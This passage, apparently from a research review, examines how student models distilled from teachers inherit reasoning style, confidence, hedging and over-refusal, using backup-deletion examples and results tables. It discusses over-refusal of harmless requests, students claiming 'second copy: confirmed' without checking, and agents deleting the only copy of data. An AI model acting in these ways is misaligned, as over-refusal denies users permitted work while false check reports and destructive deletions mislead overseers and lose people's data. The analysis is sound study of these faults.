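Later studies altered the training texts to separate form from content. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) compared about 18,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 with the same number from GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. They told GPT-4o to follow a template with stages such as exploration and verification and use phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me double-check". They also made a version of the GPT-4o traces that ended in wrong answers, and a set of answers with no traces. The table shows scores on MATH500, which has 500 competition problems.

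| Student | Before training | Answers only | Template, wrong answers | Template, right answers | R1 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.4% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 52.8% | 56.2% | 62.8% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.8% | 78.8% | 80.2% | 83.4% | 89.0% |

The template gave the two smaller students most of the benefit of R1's traces, and the largest student about half. Even the traces with wrong answers helped more than answers alone. But Lippmann and Yang do not claim that style is enough, because the reasoning in those traces was still correct up to the final answer. On a test of 198 difficult science questions, the advantage over answers alone was only about three questions for two of the students and zero for the third.

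*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of damaging the reasoning in training traces. It trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different versions of 4,618 traces and averaged the model's scores on four mathematics tests.

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reach wrong answers | 63.1% |
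| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All words such as "wait" and "but" targeted for removal | 63.0% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, solution kept | 49.5% |
| All reasoning steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

The student could learn from reasoning that contained a surprising number of false statements or lacked the typical phrases of reasoning, but only if the steps followed from one another. After training on shuffled steps, it did no better than before training, even though it began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. "Structure" in this study therefore means the logical connection between steps, which is much closer to substance than sentence style is.

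A student can copy the phrases and length of its teacher's reasoning without reproducing their function. *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people need for the same problems. The teachers wrote more on problems that people find harder (a correlation of 0.64), but the students copied the length and not this relationship. A risk-reasoning student with the same fault would write as much about clearing the package cache as about deleting the backup.

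Such faults could occur partly because the important steps are rare. *Beyond Imitation* (2024) estimates that key steps make up only about 4.7% of a reasoning text, and warns that student models may imitate the rest and get those steps wrong.

### Why mathematics may be a poor guide to judging harm

A student model may already have learned most of the mathematics it needs. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 85% of the MATH500 problems before Li, Cao and colleagues trained it, so it mainly had to learn from the traces to work for longer and check its results. A small agent, however, may not have learned that a certain command skips the trash, and it could not learn this from an analysis in which that fact was scrambled.

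Wrong answers in mathematics also vary too much for a student to learn a consistent rule from them, but every wrong analysis involving the only copy of some data ends in deletion. A student trained on thousands of these would probably learn to delete backups, however well structured the analyses were.

Errors are also easier to notice in mathematics, where a student can often catch a wrong intermediate result by checking it against the problem. A student deciding whether anyone still needs a folder can check its analysis for consistency and still be wrong, because the answer depends on people and machines outside the text. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that even in mathematics, researchers cannot mechanically check reasoning written in ordinary language and rarely test whether it is valid.

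The form of an analysis may still be more useful in risk analysis than these studies suggest. If every training analysis has a line that says whether a second copy exists, the student may learn to look for one before filling in the line, even if it never learns why the teacher cared about copies. But the student could instead learn only the wording and write "second copy: confirmed" without checking the other machine, which would make the deletion seem safe to anyone who read the line.

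## Measurements of confidence, hedging and over-caution

A student model that writes "second copy: confirmed" without checking is overconfident. Students can also err in the other direction by attaching a warning to every command or refusing harmless work. These faults look alike to someone reading the analyses, but they involve confidence, hedging and caution, and a student may copy any one of these from its teacher without the others.

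### Words, confidence and the threshold for acting

Hedges are phrases such as "this may be irreversible". Confidence is the probability that the student assigns to an outcome, either as a number in its text or in the probabilities it uses to choose its words. The threshold for acting is the probability of harm at which the student declines to act.

The right threshold for asking depends on what is at stake. If *p* is the probability that the backup folder is the only copy, *L* the harm of losing it and *c* the harm of interrupting the user, the agent should ask whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If losing the folder would be 100 times as bad as interrupting the user, the agent should ask whenever *p* is above 1%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), describes a more general rule, under which a model should hand over a decision when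 its own expected loss is larger than the other decision-maker's expected loss plus the loss from asking.

Two student models could both estimate the risk of deleting a folder at 5% and write the same warning, but a model with a 1% risk threshold would ask the user first, while one with a 20% threshold would delete the folder. Lin and colleagues describe something similar in robots, which went ahead with tasks despite uncertainty about what they saw and what they could physically do.

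Testers need three measurements. The first is how often the student gives a warning before reversible actions and before irreversible ones. The second is the level of risk at which the student stops, which testers can find by raising the risk of a task step by step. The third is calibration, which is how closely the student's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated student gives each of 100 deletions a 10% chance of doing harm, about ten should cause harm.

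### A warning with almost no information

Suppose that 10% of an agent's actions are irreversible, and the teacher writes "this may be irreversible" before 95% of them. It also writes this before 80% of the reversible actions. For someone who has just read the warning, the probability that the action is irreversible is

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 0.117

The warning raises the probability that an action is irreversible from 10% to only about 12%. If the teacher wrote it before just 5% of the reversible actions, it would raise the probability to 68%. A missing warning is more informative here because it lowers the probability to 2.7%, but the teacher omits the warning before fewer than one in five actions.

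If a student writes the warning every time, the warning is uninformative, because the probability stays at 10%. The student would still match the teacher on 81.5% of actions.

A student can end up warning before every action even if it has learned the teacher's habit perfectly. Suppose both models give the warning a probability of 95% before irreversible actions and 80% before reversible ones. Developers often set a model to pick the most likely next token each time. Both probabilities are above 50%, so a student set up this way always writes the warning. Its warnings then lose the small amount of information that the teacher's gave about whether an action was reversible.

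Developers' filters for training texts are unlikely to catch this problem, because it is visible only across many analyses. A judge model that reads one analysis at a time would probably accept "this may be irreversible", since the statement is cautious and hard to prove wrong.

Lin and colleagues describe two training methods that could help. R-tuning first tests which questions a model can answer, then trains it to express certainty in those answers and uncertainty in the rest. For risk analyses, the student would learn to express doubt about commands whose effects it had predicted wrongly, regardless of what the teacher wrote about them. The other method rewards hedged text according to how good a reader's decisions are after reading it. A warning before every action would not improve those decisions.

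To measure copied hedging directly, one would count hedging phrases in the teacher's analyses and in the student's, separately for reversible and irreversible actions. The survey covers calibration, not hedging words, and the experiments described next measured numerical confidence or refusals, so they are only indirect evidence about hedging in agents.

### Certainty without the evidence

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue that a student can become overconfident because its teacher has information it lacks. They studied on-policy distillation, which is also used to help students handle unfamiliar states. In their tests, the teacher is the same model as the student, but its prompt also includes privileged context, such as a worked solution or feedback from the environment. The model ends each answer with a statement such as "Confidence: 0.85". The teacher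 is rightly almost certain when it has the solution in its prompt. The training loss covers the confidence statement as well as the reasoning, so the student learns to state near-certainty without having seen the solution.

To state the argument mathematically, let *x* be what the student sees, *z* the privileged context, μ(*x*) the probability of success given *x* alone, and μ_T(*x*, *z*) the probability given both. If *z* is informative, μ_T can vary with *z* while *x* stays the same, so no rule based on *x* alone can reproduce it. The prediction from *x* that minimizes expected squared error is μ(*x*), which is the confidence a calibrated student should state.

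Missing information alone therefore does not make a student overconfident, because a student that averaged over all possible contexts would be calibrated. Zhang and colleagues add that developers choose helpful contexts, such as correct solutions, which makes the average of μ_T higher than μ(*x*). They also point out that the teacher's answers vary less than the student's, so training to match them penalises the student for variation that reflects real uncertainty.

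The earlier teacher that knew a folder was the only copy would have a similar effect. Suppose developers replay many old incidents and tell the teacher in advance which deletions caused harm. Among folders that look identical to the student, 30% were the only copy. The teacher correctly writes "This is the only copy" about those and "A second copy exists" about the rest. At best, supervised fine-tuning teaches the student to write each sentence as often as the teacher did, so it writes "This is the only copy" about a random 30% of these folders. It should instead write that each folder has about a 30% chance of being the only copy.

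The choice of incidents can make this worse. If developers keep only the cases where a deletion caused harm, the student learns to write "This is the only copy" about every such folder.

On-policy training can also make the student more certain than the frequencies justify. The loss in these methods is

L = Σₜ KL( p_S(· | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) ‖ p_T(· | *x*, *z*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) )

where *y* is the student's answer and the two models are in the opposite order from Fu and colleagues' loss. This order heavily penalises text that the teacher considers very unlikely. Suppose the student can write only one of the two sentences, and the teacher gives the true one a probability of 99%. The loss is then lowest when the student writes "A second copy exists" 86% of the time, although this is true of only 70% of the folders. If the teacher gives the true sentence 99.9%, the figure is 94%. So a more certain teacher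 pushes the student further toward the more common case, which here means overlooking more of the only copies.

### What happened to the students' confidence

Zhang and colleagues tested this on science questions and on tasks that require the right tool calls. The table shows each model's average stated confidence and accuracy. The middle column is for SDFT, a method whose teacher sees expert demonstrations, and the last is for the researchers' correction.

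| Model and task | Before training | After distillation | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 90% sure, 31% right | 97% sure, 49% right | 38% sure, 50% right |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 97% sure, 65% right | 99.6% sure, 68% right | 70% sure, 71% right |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 83% sure, 34% right | 88% sure, 45% right | 53% sure, 45% right |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 91% sure, 54% right | 98% sure, 68% right | 89% sure, 72% right |

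The researchers write that distillation made overconfidence worse, but their figures don't support this if overconfidence means the gap between confidence and accuracy. Confidence rose in all four cases, but accuracy rose more, so the gap narrowed every time. The same is true of all four cases with SDPO, a second distillation method. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, SDPO reduced the gap from 59 points to 13.

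In some cases, however, confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured how often a correct answer received strictly higher confidence than an incorrect one, counting ties as failures. For Qwen3-8B on tool tasks, this fell from 40% to 8.5% after SDFT, because nearly every answer had a confidence close to 1. It also fell for Olmo on science questions but rose in the other two cases. If a student model gives everything 99.6% confidence, those scores don't help a user with limited time choose which of an agent's actions to check, and neither does a warning before every action.

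The privileged teacher may not be the main cause of the overconfidence. The same study also trained students with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that has no such teacher. Their calibration errors (the average difference between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence) were 17 and 30 points for Qwen3-8B and 35 and 29 for Olmo. With SDPO, which uses a privileged teacher, the errors were 16 and 30 points for Qwen3-8B and 29 and 31 for Olmo, slightly lower in three of the four cases. The mathematical argument therefore describes one possible source of overconfidence, and other kinds of training can produce about as much.

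### Replacing the teacher's confidence

The proposed correction, CaOPD, takes the reasoning from the teacher and the confidence from the student's own success rate. The student answers the same question several times (eight attempts were enough), and a checker marks each answer. If five of the eight are right, the target confidence is 0.625. The method replaces the confidence in both the student's answer and the teacher's privileged context with this number, then trains with the same loss as before.

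This greatly reduced the gap without lowering accuracy by more than half a point in any comparison. Two methods that add a penalty for miscalibration to reinforcement learning lowered accuracy more. On science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 66% and 62% with these methods, compared with 75% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 80% with CaOPD.

Some students were poorly calibrated even after the correction. Qwen3-8B became underconfident on science, and Olmo's average confidence in its tool calls still exceeded its accuracy by 17 points. On tool tasks, Qwen3-8B's average confidence was 70% and its accuracy was 71%, but its calibration error was still 23 points because overconfident and underconfident answers cancelled out in the average. After training on tool tasks, Qwen3-8B had a calibration error on chemistry questions of 36 points with the correction and 60 with SDFT alone.

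With the teacher that knows which deletions caused harm, developers could have the student judge each folder eight times and check its judgments against the outcome. But all eight judgments concern the same hidden fact, which is whether the folder has a duplicate. A student that always predicts that deletion is safe will be right all eight times if a duplicate exists, and never for an identical-looking folder that is the only copy. Training on both kinds of folder teaches the student the average of these two success rates.

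That average is correct only for the mix of folders in the training data, which usually contains more dangerous cases than real use does. Suppose half of the unexplained backup folders in training hold the only copy of their data, but in real use one in ten does. A student that learned the training average will then overstate the risk by a factor of five. The correction would remove the false certainty but leave the student too cautious.

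### Confidence in the teacher's probabilities

*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (Brown and Russell, 2026) used Hinton's method of learning from the teacher's probabilities to train an 86-million-parameter classifier on algebra problems with five possible answers. The teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, had an average confidence of 74.5% and was right 44.7% of the time. The student's average confidence was 48%, and it was right 26.6% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

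Brown and Russell conclude that the teacher's miscalibration passed to the student. These four numbers alone can't establish that, because the paper doesn't report confidence for a student trained only on the correct answers, which might have been just as overconfident. The student's gap of 21 points was also smaller than the teacher's 30.

A second comparison in the same study is better evidence. The researchers trained a probe, a small network that predicts the answer from the teacher's internal activations. The probe was 52% confident and 50.3% accurate. A student trained on the probe's probabilities was 35.5% confident and 29.4% accurate. It was 12.5 points less confident than the student trained on the more confident teacher, though both students had the same architecture and the same problems. The probe was also more accurate than the teacher and had been trained on the correct answers,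 so the two sources differed in more than confidence.

A student trained on written risk analyses doesn't have access to the teacher's probabilities, but it can partly infer them if the data include several samples for each state. Rejection sampling removes this information. If a teacher correctly declines to delete a folder in six samples out of eight, and the filter keeps only correct decisions, the training data contain six refusals and no deletions. The student learns the right decision for that folder without any sign that the case was difficult.

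### Calibration over a whole task

An agent can be calibrated at every step and still misjudge its chance of finishing a task safely. Suppose each of ten steps has a 95% chance of going well, and the agent states this correctly. If failures are independent, all ten steps go well about 60% of the time. The chance is 95% if the failures always happen in the same runs, and 50% if they never happen in the same run. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so an agent's errors are unlikely to be independent. Lin and colleagues confirmed in recorded agent runs that errors at different steps were related.

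Distillation adds another problem, because confidence that is correct for the teacher can be wrong for the student. A teacher might be right that moving a folder to the trash is 99% safe, since it always restores a folder that someone turns out to need. A student that copies the 99% but sometimes empties the trash too early is overconfident. Lin and colleagues call this error the calibration-transfer gap and define it as the worst miscalibration, on the student's runs, of an estimator calibrated on the teacher's runs. The gap can grow over a long task as the student's mistakes lead it to states the teacher rarely reached.

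Nobody seems to know how large this gap is in practice. None of the 120 papers in the survey's core collection tests whether predictions of whole-task success are calibrated on runs produced by a student. Some related work transfers calibrated beliefs about single turns. The survey concludes that calibration transfer to smaller student agents is largely untested, and that it is unclear whether on-policy distillation would help.

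Stated confidence has limited value even without distillation. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, and the agents' own confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence late in the runs. Evaluations of a student's risk estimates should therefore report late steps separately, since an agent's most damaging actions may come then.

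### A teacher that refuses almost everything

A model's threshold for declining can change while its stated confidence stays the same, and two studies of chat models seem to disagree about how distillation affects that threshold. In *SafeSteer* (2026), Li, An and colleagues made teachers by adding a "refusal direction" to a model's internal activations. These teachers refused nearly everything. One answered a request for an easy way to clean a showerhead by saying that doing so was not recommended or safe.

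The researchers then trained the original model on its own answers to 100 harmful requests, with the steered version as the teacher. The table shows the share of 805 harmless requests that each model refused.

| Model | Before training | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.2% | 4.0% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.4% | 2.7% | 96.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.1% | 2.2% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.6% | 1.2% | 100% |

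The students did not inherit the teacher's over-refusal. The two Qwen students refused about twice as often as before, but this was only 14 and 11 more refusals out of 805. These counts come from a search for phrases such as "I cannot" and "not recommended", so some of the matches may have been helpful answers with a caveat.

The two Llama students also learned little from their teachers. Training reduced the average success rate of harmful requests only from 5.3% to 4.1% for the smaller Llama model and from 3.8% to 3.5% for the larger one, while the teachers' rate was zero. Because these students barely moved toward their teachers, they couldn't have picked up much of the teachers' over-refusal either. The Qwen results are more impressive because harmful requests succeeded about a third as often after training (4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B), and the students still refused few harmless requests.

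### Refusals of harmless moral questions

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary instruction-tuned models and found much more over-refusal in the distilled ones. One test asked whether everyday actions were wrong, such as telling a scared little brother that the dentist would hurt him. The distilled models refused to answer 32% of these questions, while the ordinary models refused 0.52%.

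The researchers did not test DeepSeek-R1 itself, so this does not show that the students learned the habit from it. Refusals also rose, to 15.8%, in models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so the increase may not require imitating a teacher.

How the study counts refusals is also unclear. It reports 83% refusals and 26% accuracy for another group of models, which learned from reasoning demonstrations. These add up to more than 100%, so either some responses counted as both refusals and correct answers, or accuracy covers only the questions that the models answered. This affects how to read the distilled models' 52% accuracy. If refusals count as errors, these models were right on 77% of the questions they answered and may have skipped the harder ones. If accuracy leaves refusals out, they did little better than guessing between "wrong" and "not wrong", and their refusals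 had no visible benefit.

The distilled models were too cautious about everyday morality and not cautious enough about facts they could not know, a combination that a single over-refusal score would miss. On questions about events after their training data ended, where declining is often the right response, they refused 8% of the time, compared with 25% for the ordinary models. For an agent, the equivalent would be refusing to clear a package cache while confidently describing a folder it had never opened.

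### Why the two studies differ

The studies differ in almost every part of the method, so their results can both be correct.

| | Li and colleagues | Kini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | The student's own model, steered to refuse | A different and stronger model |
| Teacher's over-refusal | Nearly total | Unknown |
| Training text | The student's own answers to harmful requests | The teacher's reasoning and answers |
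| Scope of the loss | 50 safety-related tokens | The whole response |
| Harmless test | Ordinary requests | Moral judgments |

The choice of training requests is the most plausible explanation for the low refusal rates in Li and colleagues' study. The teacher refuses everything, which is correct for harmful requests and wrong for harmless ones, but the student never received the teacher's signal on harmless requests. Developers can apparently train a student with a seriously flawed teacher if they use the teacher only on requests where the flaw does no damage.

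This would be hard to replicate for risk analyses. A student that has to distinguish a folder that is the only copy from one that is a duplicate needs examples of both, but an overcautious teacher would write that the agent should not delete the duplicates either. Developers would have to get the duplicate examples from another teacher, or discard the wrong ones with a filter that checks them against the correct decision.

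Limiting the loss to 50 tokens may also have helped, since most of the student's vocabulary received no direct training signal. The researchers also trained students without this limit, but they reported the effect only on mathematics and coding, not on refusals of harmless requests. The selected tokens include words such as "illegal" and "harmful". A similar list for risk analyses would probably include "irreversible", which can also appear in an accurate analysis of a safe action ("this is not irreversible"). Training on such a list could change how often the student uses the word without improving its judgment of which actions are irreversible.

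The choice of test could also explain some of the difference. A request to clean a showerhead looks harmless, while a question about whether someone acted wrongly resembles the material that safety training teaches models to avoid. Li and colleagues' student models might refuse more often when a harmless request looks dangerous, such as a request to delete a duplicate backup.

Two more tests would make the results easier to compare. The first is to ask DeepSeek-R1 the same moral questions as its students. If it answers nearly all of them, the students' refusals must have another source. The second is to add harmless requests to Li and colleagues' training set, using the same steered teacher. This would show whether the students avoided the teacher's over-refusal only because they had never trained on harmless requests.
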